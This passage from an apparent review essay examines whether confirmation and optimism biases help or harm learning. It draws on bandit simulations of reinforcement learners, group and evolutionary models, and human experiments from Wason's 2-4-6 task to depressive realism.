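Lefebvre and colleagues point out that an unbiased learner could do as well as a biased one if its choices were less noisy. In the example above, cutting the temperature to about a third of its value would be enough. They think some noise may be unavoidable in people, in which case storing exaggerated estimates is a sensible protection. A computer can compare 0.6 with 0.4 exactly. If it had to send the result through a noisy channel, it could exaggerate the gap when sending it and leave the stored estimates unchanged. As with the animal that jumps at sticks, the behaviour is useful, and the false belief is one way to produce it.

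Most of the harm from false estimates also doesn't show up in the bandit task, because the learner uses them only to choose between the same two machines. Suppose the casino starts charging 0.7 coins a play and the learner can leave. An unbiased learner estimates the better machine's average payout at 0.6 coins and leaves. The biased learner estimates it at 0.82, so it keeps playing and loses an average of 0.1 coins per round.

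### When the learner sees only its own result

In everyday life, people often don't find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. If the learner sees results only from the machine it plays, wins support its choice and losses count against it, so confirmation bias becomes optimism, a tendency to learn more from wins than from losses.

Optimism widens the gap between a learner's estimates for two poor machines but narrows it for two good ones. After enough plays of both, a learner that gives wins three times the weight of losses will rate machines that pay 30 and 10 per cent of the time at 0.56 and 0.25, a gap of 0.31 instead of the true 0.2. But it will rate machines that pay 90 and 70 per cent of the time at 0.96 and 0.88, a gap of less than 0.09, because no estimate can go above 1 and the better machine's estimate has little room to rise. For these two good machines,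 a pessimist that gave losses three times the weight of wins would have a gap of 0.31.

Cazé and van der Meer first showed that the best bias depends on the odds in this way, and Lefebvre and colleagues confirmed it. So no single bias is best everywhere, and a learner needs to know whether rewards are common or rare before it knows which bias to adopt. Brody and colleagues raise a related objection to this type of explanation, noting that people's biases don't always vary with the rewards on offer.

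In *CM-DQN*, Shen and Feng (2024) tried a similar bias in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates the value of each action. Their program had to land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. Whenever a result was worse than the network had predicted, the biased version adjusted the network as usual and then partly undid the adjustment. It scored higher than both the unbiased version and a version that partly undid adjustments after better-than-predicted results instead.

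This is weak evidence, because Shen and Feng ran the spacecraft experiment with one random seed and acknowledge that some of the difference could be chance. The program also received only the results of actions it took, some of which were chosen at random for exploration. It learned less from results that were worse than expected, whether or not it had rated the action highest, so the experiment tested optimism more than confirmation bias.

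### Bias or stability?

Learners can also avoid overreacting to bad luck by reacting less to everything as they gain experience. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, argues that researchers can easily mistake this for bias. He considers a learner that begins with no idea how often a machine pays and updates by Bayes' rule. After t results, its learning rate for the next one is

1 ÷ (t + 3)

The first result therefore gets a rate of 1/3, and after 20 results the rate has fallen to 1/23. Wins and losses always get the same rate, so the learner has no bias.

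To see why it might look biased, take three learners that have each seen 20 results. Each rates its usual machine at 0.65 and the other at 0.45. Its usual machine now loses and the other wins:

| Learner | Usual machine | Other machine | Higher-rated machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, constant rate of 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.56 | Other |
| Biased, rates of 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.51 | Usual |
| Unbiased, shrinking rate | 0.62 | 0.47 | Usual |

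The biased learner and the one with the shrinking learning rate both keep choosing the same option. A researcher who sees only their choices and assumes constant learning rates can explain this persistence only by assuming that the learners give losses less weight. When Godara simulated the unbiased Bayesian learner and fitted the usual constant-rate model to its choices, the fit showed a confirmation bias that the learner didn't have. This casts doubt on some of the evidence for confirmation bias in people.

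Godara also suggests that this is why biased learners have earned more in simulations, since the unbiased learners they were compared with had constant learning rates. This is true of many of the comparisons, but not all. One unbiased learner in Lefebvre and colleagues' study averaged everything it had seen, so its learning rate also shrank, yet it still earned less when choices were noisy. Its estimates were very stable, but they settled near the true odds, and the gap between them was small enough for noise to overcome. So stability seems to be enough when a learner can act reliably on its estimates, but exaggerating the gap also helps when it can't.

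A shrinking rate makes a learner very slow to adapt to change. If two machines swap odds after 500 rounds, a learner that averages everything will need about 500 more to reverse its ranking of them. Lefebvre and colleagues compared the bias against a shrinking rate only where the odds stayed fixed. Where the odds change, a fairer comparison would be with an unbiased learner that lowers its rate when its predictions are working and raises it when they begin to fail.

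Godara proposes an experiment to tell bias from a shrinking learning rate. After the usual task, people would choose between one of the old machines and a new one. Someone who correctly rates the old machine at 60 per cent should switch to a new one that pays out 70 per cent of the time, while someone who rates the old machine at 82 per cent should stay. The test works only if people learn about the new machine without bias, perhaps by being told its odds. A biased learner who learned about the new machine by playing it would come to rate it at about 88 per cent and would switch too.

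### Simply repeating a choice

Another rival explanation is habit. A learner might tend to repeat its recent choices regardless of how they turned out. It would then resist switching after a bad result even if its estimates were accurate. If habit gave the same protection against noise, the learner would not need biased estimates.

Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, let the two tendencies compete. They simulated populations of 1,000 learners, each with its own learning rates for wins and losses, level of noise, and tendency to repeat or alternate its choices. The learners saw only the results of the machines they played. After 160 rounds, the simulation ranked them by how often they had chosen the better machine. The bottom 5 per cent left no descendants, the top 5 per cent left two, and the rest left one. The simulation ran for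 200 generations.

In an environment where the machines paid 75 and 25 per cent of the time, populations that started with random settings evolved to learn more from wins than losses in all 100 runs, but evolved a tendency to repeat choices in only 36 of them. When the learners started out learning more from wins, the tendency to repeat choices never evolved.

The tendency to repeat choices did well when learners had a long time with the same machines, because they had usually found the better one. It never evolved when the machines paid out 55 and 45 per cent of the time, where an early choice was likely to be wrong, or when the machines swapped odds during the task. Repetition strengthens a bad choice as readily as a good one, whereas a learner that favours wins still needs wins to strengthen a choice.

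The preference for wins evolved in only 36 per cent of runs when the machines paid out 95 and 45 per cent of the time, and in none when they swapped odds 31 times in 160 rounds. After a swap, a loss on the familiar machine is the first sign that the odds have changed, so learners did better by giving losses more weight.

These results suggest that habit can't fully replace the bias. But Hoxha and colleagues' learners each kept the same rates for life, so evolution could not produce the kind of learner Godara describes, which learns quickly at first and then slows down.

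### Learners that watch one another

Learners in a group can see some of the evidence they would miss alone. For example, someone who always buys ice cream at one shop can see what customers carry out of the shop next door. Tarantola and colleagues had suggested that confirmation bias helps only if the learner doesn't dismiss evidence about the options it rejected. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, therefore expected the bias to work better in larger groups.

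The simulated groups had up to 20 learners, and each member saw every other member's choices and results. Biased learners used a learning rate of 0.15 for results that confirmed their beliefs and 0.05 for results that contradicted them, while unbiased learners used 0.1 for both. The machines paid out 30 and 10 per cent of the time in the poor environment, 60 and 40 per cent in the mixed one, and 90 and 70 per cent in the rich one. Over 100 rounds, biased groups earned more than unbiased groups in most conditions. The exceptions were learners on their own in the mixed environment and groups of fewer than four in the rich one.

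Larger groups also coped better with strong bias. In the rich environment, after 1,000 rounds, the average chance of choosing the better machine was:

| Group size | No bias | Ratio of rates 3 to 1 | Ratio of rates 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | not given here | 69% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | 87% |

The best ratio in the mixed and rich environments was between 2:1 and 3:1. In the poor environment, increasing the bias helped until the benefit levelled off.

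The unbiased learners' score of 84 per cent reflects noise in their choices more than poor learning. Bergerot and colleagues scored a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so the two machines' average payoffs differed by 0.4. At the level of noise they used, even a learner that knew the odds exactly would choose the better machine only 83 per cent of the time. This also explains why the unbiased learners gained nothing from larger groups, since more evidence can't help a learner that already knows the odds. The biased groups did better because they exaggerated the difference between the machines, which reduced the effect of noise on their choices.

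If the noise were removed completely, however, and everyone began on the 70 per cent machine and it paid well, the group might never try the better one. An unbiased group would need to explore first, then choose more consistently once it had learned enough.

### When bias harms the group

Small groups did badly in the rich environment partly because they were too optimistic. With so few members, often nobody was playing one of the two machines, so nobody saw it lose. The learners overrated both machines, and the gap between their estimates of the two shrank. A larger group was more likely to have somebody playing each machine and seeing its losses.

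When bias was strong, one learner in a pair also often did well while the other did badly in the mixed and rich environments, even though each could see all of the other's results. In the mixed environment, the learner that did badly could come to prefer the worse machine. This gap disappeared when Bergerot and colleagues made the learners explore more, but small biased groups in the rich environment still did worse than unbiased ones.

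These groups all faced odds that never changed. Bergerot and colleagues suspect that biased groups would be at a disadvantage in changing conditions, because the bias makes them slower to leave an option they favour. The researchers also assumed that every learner could see everyone else's results accurately, which is unrealistic for large groups of people.

Gabriel and O'Connor used a different kind of model to study groups that exchange opinions. According to Bergerot and colleagues, the study found that moderate confirmation bias improved the group's learning, while strong bias harmed consensus and led to polarisation. The strongest biases did the most harm in small groups. Gabriel and O'Connor link these results to Mercier and Sperber's idea that the bias helps groups argue well.

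This benefit differs from the one in the bandit simulations and is closer to the one Solomon saw in the geologists' dispute. If the better of two treatments happens to fail in its first few trials, a few stubborn laboratories will keep testing it, and the others can change their minds when the results improve. This works only if the stubborn laboratories report their results honestly and the rest are still willing to listen. If both sides are strongly biased, they could keep testing their favourite treatments without ever agreeing.

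## Laboratory experiments on confirmation bias in people

Researchers have to infer people's biases from behaviour, whereas they can program a simulated learner with an exact bias. A sound method can therefore look like a bias if it fails in the particular task the experimenter chose. This may have happened in one of the most famous experiments on confirmation bias, in which students tried to guess a rule about numbers.

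### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down sets of three numbers, giving a reason for each set, and he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so, and they could keep trying for up to 45 minutes.

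The rule was that the numbers must increase. Most students suspected something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". One tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All of these fitted the rule, so she announced that each number must be two more than the last. But any other increasing numbers would have fitted too. To tell the two rules apart, she needed to try a set that broke her own, such as 1, 4, 9.

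Six students got the rule right the first time they announced one, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried an average of 8 sets of numbers, compared with fewer than 4 for the 22. They had also tried far more sets that conflicted with the ideas they had written down.

After Wason told a student that a rule was wrong, the next set of numbers the student tried still fitted that rule in more than half of cases. One student said that the numbers must rise in regular steps. Told that this was wrong, he then proposed that the first two numbers could be any that increased, and that the third must exceed the second by the same amount, which is the same rule in different words. Wason compared this to blaming a failed spell on its pronunciation.

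He concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific. He thought it unlikely that some students had simply found it easier to ask him if a rule was right. Still, many students adapted quickly. Of the 13 who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten gave the correct rule on their next attempt.

### When looking for a "yes" is the better test

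*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argued that the students were using a positive test strategy, meaning they tested sets that fit their own rule, and that this is usually a good way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong. It failed here because every set that goes up by two also increases, so any set that fit the students' rule also fit the true one and got a "yes".

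If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who suspected "numbers that go up by two" would have had the opposite problem. Any set that broke her rule would also have broken the true one, so negative tests would never have revealed her mistake, but a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 could have. A student cannot know in advance which situation she is in.

Positive tests are especially useful when a hypothesis is about something rare. Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 residents have an illness, and a doctor suspects that it affects exactly the 100 people who drink from a certain well. In fact, 60 of the drinkers are ill and 40 are healthy, while the other 40 ill people drink elsewhere. If the doctor examines a random drinker, she has a 40 per cent chance of finding a healthy one, which would disprove the hypothesis. If she examines a random person who doesn't drink from the well,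 her chance of finding an ill one is 40 in 9,900, or about 0.4 per cent.

When the hypothesis picks out as many people as really have the illness, the advantage of the positive test depends only on the proportion of people who are ill, p:

chance that a positive test disproves the hypothesis ÷ chance that a negative test does = (1 − p) ÷ p

Here the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.01, so the positive test is 99 times as likely as the negative test to disprove the hypothesis. The two tests are equally likely to disprove it when half the population is ill, and the negative test is more likely to do so when more than half is ill.

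The doctor should still care about ill people who don't drink from the well, because they show that the illness has another cause. But she can find them much faster by asking patients where they drink than by examining thousands of healthy people, since four in ten patients will name another source. Klayman and Ha count this as a positive test too, because it starts from cases where the illness is known to be present. Someone who saw her study only patients and people who drink from the well might accuse her of looking for confirmation, but this is the quickest way for her to find out that she is wrong.

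The students' hypothesis was much too narrow, so this reasoning didn't apply to them. About a sixth of all possible sets of three numbers are increasing, and far fewer go up by two. A student who tried random sets that didn't fit her hypothesis would therefore have had about a one in six chance of disproving it each time.

The students therefore chose reasonable tests but were too confident in their conclusions. The set 8, 10, 12 was certain to fit both the narrow rule and the broad one, so the likelihood ratio between them was 1, and no number of similar sets could favour the narrow rule. The students seem to have overlooked the broad rule, so they didn't notice that their evidence didn't rule it out.

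A small change to the task supports this reading. In an experiment described by Klayman and Ha, Tweney and colleagues told people that every set was either a "DAX" or a "MED", instead of telling them whether it fit a rule. Increasing sets were DAX and all others were MED. People used even fewer negative tests than usual but were much more successful, because they looked for positive examples of both rules. Having a second hypothesis to test helped them without making them keener to disprove their own ideas.

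People also seem to test hypotheses better when they don't have to invent them. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with them. This is hard to explain if people are generally reluctant to look for contrary evidence.

### Judging studies of the death penalty

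The students had little reason to care whether numbers went up by two, but people do care whether the death penalty deters murder. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty evidence on both sides of that question. Each group judged the research that agreed with its own view more favourably. Everyone had seen the same evidence, so a biased search could not explain the difference.

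Hutmacher and colleagues report that later researchers have found this basic effect many times, with different topics, materials and measures, although they want more systematic replications of the field's main findings. The effect is usually modest. Herd estimates that people in such studies typically rate evidence that supports their views about 8 to 16 per cent higher, for example 4 instead of 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Several later studies found that unwelcome evidence can change people's minds, particularly when they trust science or learn that scientists agree.

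Some philosophers and psychologists defend the harsher ratings. If a person's views rest on years of experience and argument, an argument against them probably contains a mistake, so it makes sense to look for one. As in the newspaper example, even a perfect Bayesian loses trust in a source that contradicts something probable. But this defence depends on how people formed their earlier views. If they formed them by choosing whom to trust, they can't treat those views as a neutral standard for judging everyone else.

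Simon and Read take a stricter view. One of their norms is that reasoning should run only from evidence to conclusions, so a conclusion someone already holds should not affect how they evaluate new evidence. Under this norm, any difference between the two groups' ratings is a bias, while under Bayes' rule only part of it may be. Measuring the difference in an experiment doesn't show which norm is right.

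Experiments can test whether people's wishes, as well as their beliefs, affect how they judge evidence. Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them rate the methods of an invented study of the policy. Some people knew the study's results and others didn't, and the ratings of those who didn't gave a baseline that most such experiments lack. Beliefs and preferences each affected the ratings. A surprising result can be a sign of a hidden flaw, so it was reasonable for prior beliefs to have some effect, even on ratings of the methods. The effect of preferences is harder to justify, although Hutmacher and colleagues point out that asking about beliefs and preferences separately may not fully separate them, since people may believe a policy works because they like it.

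Another way to separate the effects of preferences from those of prior beliefs is to give people a new preference at random, so that differences in prior beliefs can't cause the result. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski gave participants a personality test and falsely told them that their results matched the character of a randomly chosen nation, such as France. Even this weak attachment had a small but reliable effect on how they judged information.

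### Learning from the option not chosen

Confirmation bias also appears in non-political tasks. The learning rule in the bandit simulations came from Palminteri and colleagues. They had people choose repeatedly between options and sometimes also showed them what the rejected option would have paid.

Showing people the result of the option they rejected helps to separate confirmation bias from optimism. Suppose someone rates the rejected option at 0.5. Their learning rate is 0.3 for results they favour and 0.1 for others. An optimist favours wins, so a win on the rejected option would raise its rating to 0.65, while a loss would lower it only to 0.45. Someone with confirmation bias favours results that support their choice, so a win would raise the rating only to 0.55, while a loss would lower it to 0.35. Palminteri and colleagues found the second pattern, with people learning more from the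 rejected option's losses and the chosen option's wins.

Godara's objection applies here, since an unbiased learner whose learning rate shrinks with experience can produce similar choices. It is also unclear how far the result applies to opinions on the death penalty. Palminteri and Lebreton, whom Hutmacher and colleagues quote, leave open whether the two kinds of bias come from the same processes in the brain or arose separately. If they arose separately, a designer could remove one and keep the other, and the rewards that biased learners earned in the simulations would not be a reason to keep political bias.

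### Wishes have to look reasonable

Even when wishes affect beliefs, people can't believe whatever they like. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for supporting facts and draw the conclusion only if they find enough. They feel objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts.

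In one of her experiments with Sanitioso, students read that either extraverts or introverts did better academically. Those who read that introverts did better then described themselves as less extraverted than the others did. But most of the students were extraverts, and they still described themselves that way. She later ran two memory experiments with Sanitioso and Fong. In one, students who had learned that introversion was desirable recalled more occasions when they had been introverted. In the other, students who had learned this recalled such occasions faster. Extraverts can usually remember some of these occasions, but too few to conclude that they are introverts.

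Experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, show similar limits. Festinger and Carlsmith persuaded people who had done a boring task to describe it as exciting and a lot of fun. These people later rated their enjoyment at 1.35 on average, on a scale that went up to 5, which suggests mild enjoyment at most. People who hadn't had to praise the task rated it at −0.45. In another experiment, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it, but were still opposed.

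People tend to rate themselves above average, and Dunning and colleagues found that they do so more for vague traits such as sensitivity. Someone who cries at films and someone who remembers birthdays can both claim to be unusually sensitive. The tendency weakened when the researchers gave participants a specific definition of the trait.

These limits fit Byrnes's account, in which wishes direct attention but the world-model still learns from whatever it encounters. They also suggest that much of the bias is in choosing what to consider, and that a person who recalled all the relevant memories at once might judge them quite fairly.

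### Is selective memory real?

Kunda's explanation relies heavily on memory, one of the less settled parts of the research. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that found people remember agreeable information better than disagreeable information, but the overall effect was small and varied a great deal between studies. More recent work suggests that selective memory often doesn't matter much.

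One reason may be that people have a use for facts they dislike. A politician's supporter may want to forget a scandal, but she needs to remember it if she expects to defend him. This also makes the theory hard to test, because researchers can interpret both forgetting and remembering the scandal as motivated. Reading choices are hard to interpret for the same reason, since people generally choose articles they agree with but sometimes read opposing ones in order to attack them.

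Weak effects on memory for new information don't necessarily contradict Kunda's experiments, which concern the memories that come to mind when a person is trying to support a conclusion. Those memories can be one-sided even if the person has forgotten nothing. The students who thought introversion was desirable might have remembered their parties if someone had asked about them.

Researchers also disagree about whether people update their beliefs unfairly once they have weighed the evidence. In some experiments, people seem to change their minds more for good news than for bad, but critics say this could be a statistical artifact of the experimental design. Sommer and colleagues suggest that wishes can't affect the updating step, and that any bias enters earlier, when people select and evaluate evidence. If they are right, correcting those earlier steps would be enough to remove the bias.

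### One process behind many biases

Simon and Read complain that psychologists have collected biases (one list they cite has 188) without explaining how the biases are related. They think many of the important ones come from coherence-based reasoning, their name for the process that fits beliefs together into a whole.

On this account, the brain represents a problem as a network of facts, feelings and possible conclusions. Items that seem to go together strengthen each other and conflicting items weaken each other until the network settles. The evidence determines which conclusion is strongest, but that conclusion also changes how strong the evidence seems.

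A simplified calculation shows how a narrow lead can grow. Suppose a juror gives the evidence of guilt a weight of 0.6 and the evidence of innocence a weight of 0.4, so guilt leads by 0.2. In each round, the leading side gains a quarter of the lead and the other side loses the same amount:

| Round | Guilt | Innocence | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.300 |
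| 2 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.450 |

After two rounds the lead has more than doubled, although the juror has learned nothing new. She now finds the defence witness less believable than she did at first, and she may think this is why she favours a conviction.

This can happen even if the juror doesn't want a conviction. In Kunda's account, a wish starts the process by leading a person to look for supporting facts. Simon and Read treat a wish as one more item in the network, and think an early impression or a mistaken belief can have the same effect. They consider the process essential because everyday judgements involve many ambiguous and conflicting cues, which people have to turn into a conclusion before they can act.

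If they are right, we would lose a lot by removing the process. But the juror could reach a verdict without changing her opinion of the witnesses. A lead of 0.2 is enough to choose, and a mind with a reliable record of the original weights could reach a guilty verdict while remembering that the case was close. People may be unable to keep such a record, but a machine could. The account also mostly omits where the items in the network come from, so it doesn't explain why Wason's students chose the number sets they did.

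### How small biases might add up

Herd uses the factors in this table to estimate how modest biases compound. Each factor multiplies the odds in favour of what a person already believes. "Social bias" means the bias of the people that person listens to.

| Stage | Typical thinker: own bias | Typical thinker: social bias | Very careful thinker: each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
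| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.02 |

The eight factors multiply to about 9 for the typical thinker. Herd reduces this to 6.6 because the biases won't always push in the same direction. Starting from even odds, a factor of 6.6 gives about 87 per cent confidence (Herd's figure is 86). The reduced factor for the very careful thinker is 1.39, which gives 58 per cent, the same as Herd's figure.

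Most of the typical thinker's bias comes from selecting evidence. Without the two selection factors, the same calculation gives only 66 per cent. Herd took the figure of 1.9 from a meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, in which the odds of choosing agreeable over disagreeable material were almost 2 to 1. But this figure measures what people read, and the effect on their beliefs depends on how persuasive the reading is. If someone reads 19 articles for their view and 10 against, and each article changes the odds by 10 per cent, the nine extra articles multiply the odds by 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. If each article changes the odds by only 2 per cent, the nine extra articles multiply them by about 1.2. A reader who allowed for their own selectivity would change their mind even less.

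The factors for evaluation and memory are also rough translations of experimental results. A person who rates a study 12 per cent higher doesn't necessarily give it 12 per cent more weight, and people sometimes remember an irritating counterargument better than an agreeable one. Herd found no suitable evidence on framing, so he guessed those values. He acknowledges that no experiment has measured the combined effect. Small biases plausibly compound, but their combined effect could be much smaller or larger than he estimates.

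### The missing comparison

These experiments compare people's reasoning with a standard of good reasoning. They can't show what people would lose without the bias, because they don't compare people who have it with otherwise similar people who lack it.

In the 2-4-6 task, avoiding the error seems to have taken very little time. Wason printed the records of three students who got the rule right first time, and they took 9, 10 and 16 minutes. He also printed the records of three who began with a wrong rule. Two of them took 17 and 38 minutes, and the third gave up after 45. But the careful students had only one problem to solve, and someone who tested every everyday belief this thoroughly would have little time for anything else.

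Experiments that encourage people to be accurate come closer to measuring the drawbacks of reducing bias. Kunda describes several in which people expected to have to justify their judgements to others. They thought harder and relied less on first impressions and stereotypes, but only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to do this. In one experiment, people with a stronger reason to be accurate chose more time-consuming methods. In another, thinking harder made people's judgements worse, because they let irrelevant details about a person weaken their predictions.

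These drawbacks come from thinking harder and may not come from lacking confirmation bias. To measure the drawbacks of lacking the bias, researchers would have to reduce it in a random half of a group without making them think harder, then test whether they decided more slowly, gave up sooner or were less persuasive than the rest.

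## People with less bias and what else differs in them

If a useful capacity depended on confirmation bias, people with less of the bias should be worse at something. People vary in how biased they are, so researchers can check this. But most well-known examples are of people with less of some other bias, such as optimism or the fear of losses, and these people often differ from everyone else in many other ways.

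### Intelligence and myside bias

Most research on whether less biased people differ in intelligence measures myside bias, the tendency to generate and judge arguments in a way that favours one's own opinion. In the 1980s, David Perkins asked people to list arguments about an issue. More intelligent people listed more arguments, but their advantage was much smaller for arguments against their own position. Paul Klaczynski later asked people to criticise flawed experiments. People with high verbal ability did this better whether or not they liked the conclusion, but they were just as inclined as others to be harsher on conclusions they disliked.

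The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for the same pattern in 1,484 university students. Smokers, for example, were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Across eight comparisons, there was very little sign that such gaps were smaller among more intelligent students, as they should have been if intelligence reduced the bias.

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found that many other biases were also unrelated to ability. In one experiment, some American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. The gap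 was as large among students above the median in ability as among those below it.

These results count against both the idea that intelligence removes myside bias and the idea that intelligence requires it, because the more able students were neither less nor more biased than the others.

They don't rule out a modest link in either direction. University students vary less in ability than the general population, and measures of bias are often noisy, both of which shrink correlations. The effect of noise is

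observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. Suppose the true correlation is −0.3, the ability test has a reliability of 0.8 and the measure of bias has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation would be only about −0.15, which a study of 100 students could easily miss.

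A weaker form of the second idea also remains possible. Nearly everyone has some myside bias, so these studies compare people who have more of it with people who have less. A mind might need a little of whatever produces the bias and gain nothing from having more. Intelligence tests also don't measure persistence or persuasiveness, two of the capacities that might depend on it.

More intelligent people do reason better in some ways. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, notes that scores on tests of rationality and of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, are positively correlated. Stanovich and West's explanation is that intelligence helps when people know they have to set their beliefs aside. For example, people might have to assume that everything smoked is good for your health and that cigarettes are smoked, then say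 whether it follows that cigarettes are good for your health. It does, and more intelligent people are better at seeing this when the instructions tell them to ignore what they know about cigarettes. The students who were asked about the cars got no such instruction.

So more intelligent people seem to have more capacity to correct for their beliefs but don't use it unless prompted. This fits Byrnes's account quite well. It also makes it less likely that correcting for their beliefs would reduce their intelligence, since they can do it when asked and remain just as intelligent.

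### Open-minded thinkers

Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for reasons against one's own view and weigh them fairly. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether people should take evidence against their beliefs into account. Someone who scores high ought to have less myside bias almost by definition.

Yet Stanovich and West found that the bias was also largely independent of thinking dispositions. In a 2023 review of their questionnaire, Stanovich and Maggie Toplak called this a paradox, because people who score high on it avoid many other errors, including superstition and belief in conspiracy theories.

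One possible reason is that people can sincerely approve of open-mindedness without noticing when they lack it. Another is that the bias may depend more on the belief than on the person. For example, a doctor might judge a new drug fairly but be very biased about her local football club. Either way, the questionnaire is a poor tool for finding people with little myside bias, so we can't use it to learn what such people are worse at.

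### Changing how people take in bad news

An experimenter can also try to reduce a bias directly. Sharot, Kanai and colleagues (2012), in *Selectively altering belief formation in the human brain*, did this with magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt a small area of the brain. They studied 30 healthy people aged 20 to 35, targeting the left inferior frontal gyrus (towards the front of the brain) in ten, the same area on the right in another ten, and a control site in the rest.

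The pulses lasted 40 seconds. Five minutes later, participants began estimating their chances of experiencing each of 40 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery. After each estimate they saw how common the misfortune was among people like them, and later they estimated their chances again. A figure of 30 per cent was good news for someone who had first said 40 per cent and bad news for someone who had said 10 per cent.

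The table shows how far people moved towards the figure they had seen, in percentage points:

| Area disrupted | After good news | After bad news | People who moved more after good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control site | 13.2 | 8.9 | 9 of 10 |
| Right side | 14.3 | 6.7 | 10 of 10 |
| Left side | 13.0 | 15.0 | 4 of 10 |

Disrupting the left side made people respond more to bad news but no less to good news. They remembered the figures about as well as the others and took about as long to answer.

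The bias that disappeared was optimism bias, not confirmation bias. Good and bad news both contradicted people's first estimates, so people with confirmation bias should have resisted both.

*Toward a Neurobiology of Unrealistic Optimism* (Shah, 2012) mentions work by Harris and Hahn that questions whether this kind of optimism is real. A non-smoker, for example, has good reason to put her risk of lung cancer below average and keep it there. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) defends the effect with three further tests and argues that the methods used against it are flawed. Even if the task does create an artifact, it should have affected all three groups in the stimulation experiment, so it would not easily explain the difference between them.

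The small groups, with ten people each, are a bigger worry. Half the questions asked for the chance that a misfortune would happen, and half for the chance that it wouldn't. When analysed separately, only the second kind showed even a borderline significant difference between the groups. But the results for the two kinds of question didn't differ reliably from each other either, so the groups may have been too small to tell.

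Sharot and colleagues report no later test, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted. They also didn't measure whether people made better decisions, explored less or became more anxious afterwards. They warn against concluding that the disruption improves learning in general, and suggest that it may be harmful, because underestimating risks can reduce stress and encourage exploration.

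Even a larger experiment of this kind would have trouble isolating the effects of reducing the bias, because other research has linked the left inferior frontal gyrus to suppressing unwanted memories and switching between tasks. If the participants had later become worse at switching between tasks, researchers could not have told whether the cause was reduced optimism or disruption of the region's other functions.

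### Are depressed people more realistic?

In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much a button controlled a green light. When the button had no effect, students with symptoms of depression tended to realise this, while the others tended to think they had some control. This became known as depressive realism. If it were true, it would suggest that a more accurate view of one's own influence comes with a lower mood.

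Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes a 2022 attempt by Amelia Dev and colleagues to replicate the result with 246 online workers and 134 students. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press the button. For some, the button had no effect, and the light came on in either a quarter or three quarters of the rounds. Online workers with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, the opposite of the original finding. Among students, the symptoms made little difference. Depression also had no effect on how much people overrated their scores on an intelligence test.

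In Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, Alloy objects that Dev and colleagues repeated only one of the four original experiments, the one with the weakest results, and that they measured depression in advance instead of on the day. She also points out that the people without depression didn't show the usual illusion of control. This last objection is a good one, because the study can't show that depressed people are less prone to the illusion if the people without depression didn't have it either.

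A much larger body of evidence now suggests that any overall difference is tiny. *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026) combined 151 samples totalling 33,043 people and found that depression was associated with judgement that was 0.09 standard deviations less accurate. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen depressed person would be less accurate than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 52.5 per cent of the time. Realism was more likely in tasks about control, where Alloy and Abramson found it, and distortion was more likely in severe clinical depression.

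*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* describes a proposal by Blanco and colleagues that depressed people may judge their control over a light more realistically because they press the button less. Suppose the light comes on in three quarters of rounds whether or not anyone presses. Someone who presses in 36 of 40 rounds will see the light follow about 27 presses, and will have only four rounds to find out that it also comes on without a press. Someone who presses in 20 rounds can fairly compare them with 20 rounds without a press.

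If this is right, the inactive person has better evidence but may be no better at weighing it. Inactivity would have made the person more accurate, rather than accuracy making the person inactive. Inactivity would still be a disadvantage, because the person would get fewer lights from a button that did work. *In the Twisted Fairytale of Human Agency, Irrational Beliefs Are the Unlikely Heroes* is closer to the view that accuracy makes people less active. It argues that irrational beliefs can support people's ability to act, and that some mental health problems emerge when people give such beliefs up. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to change people's beliefs about their control and see whether they then pressed the button less.

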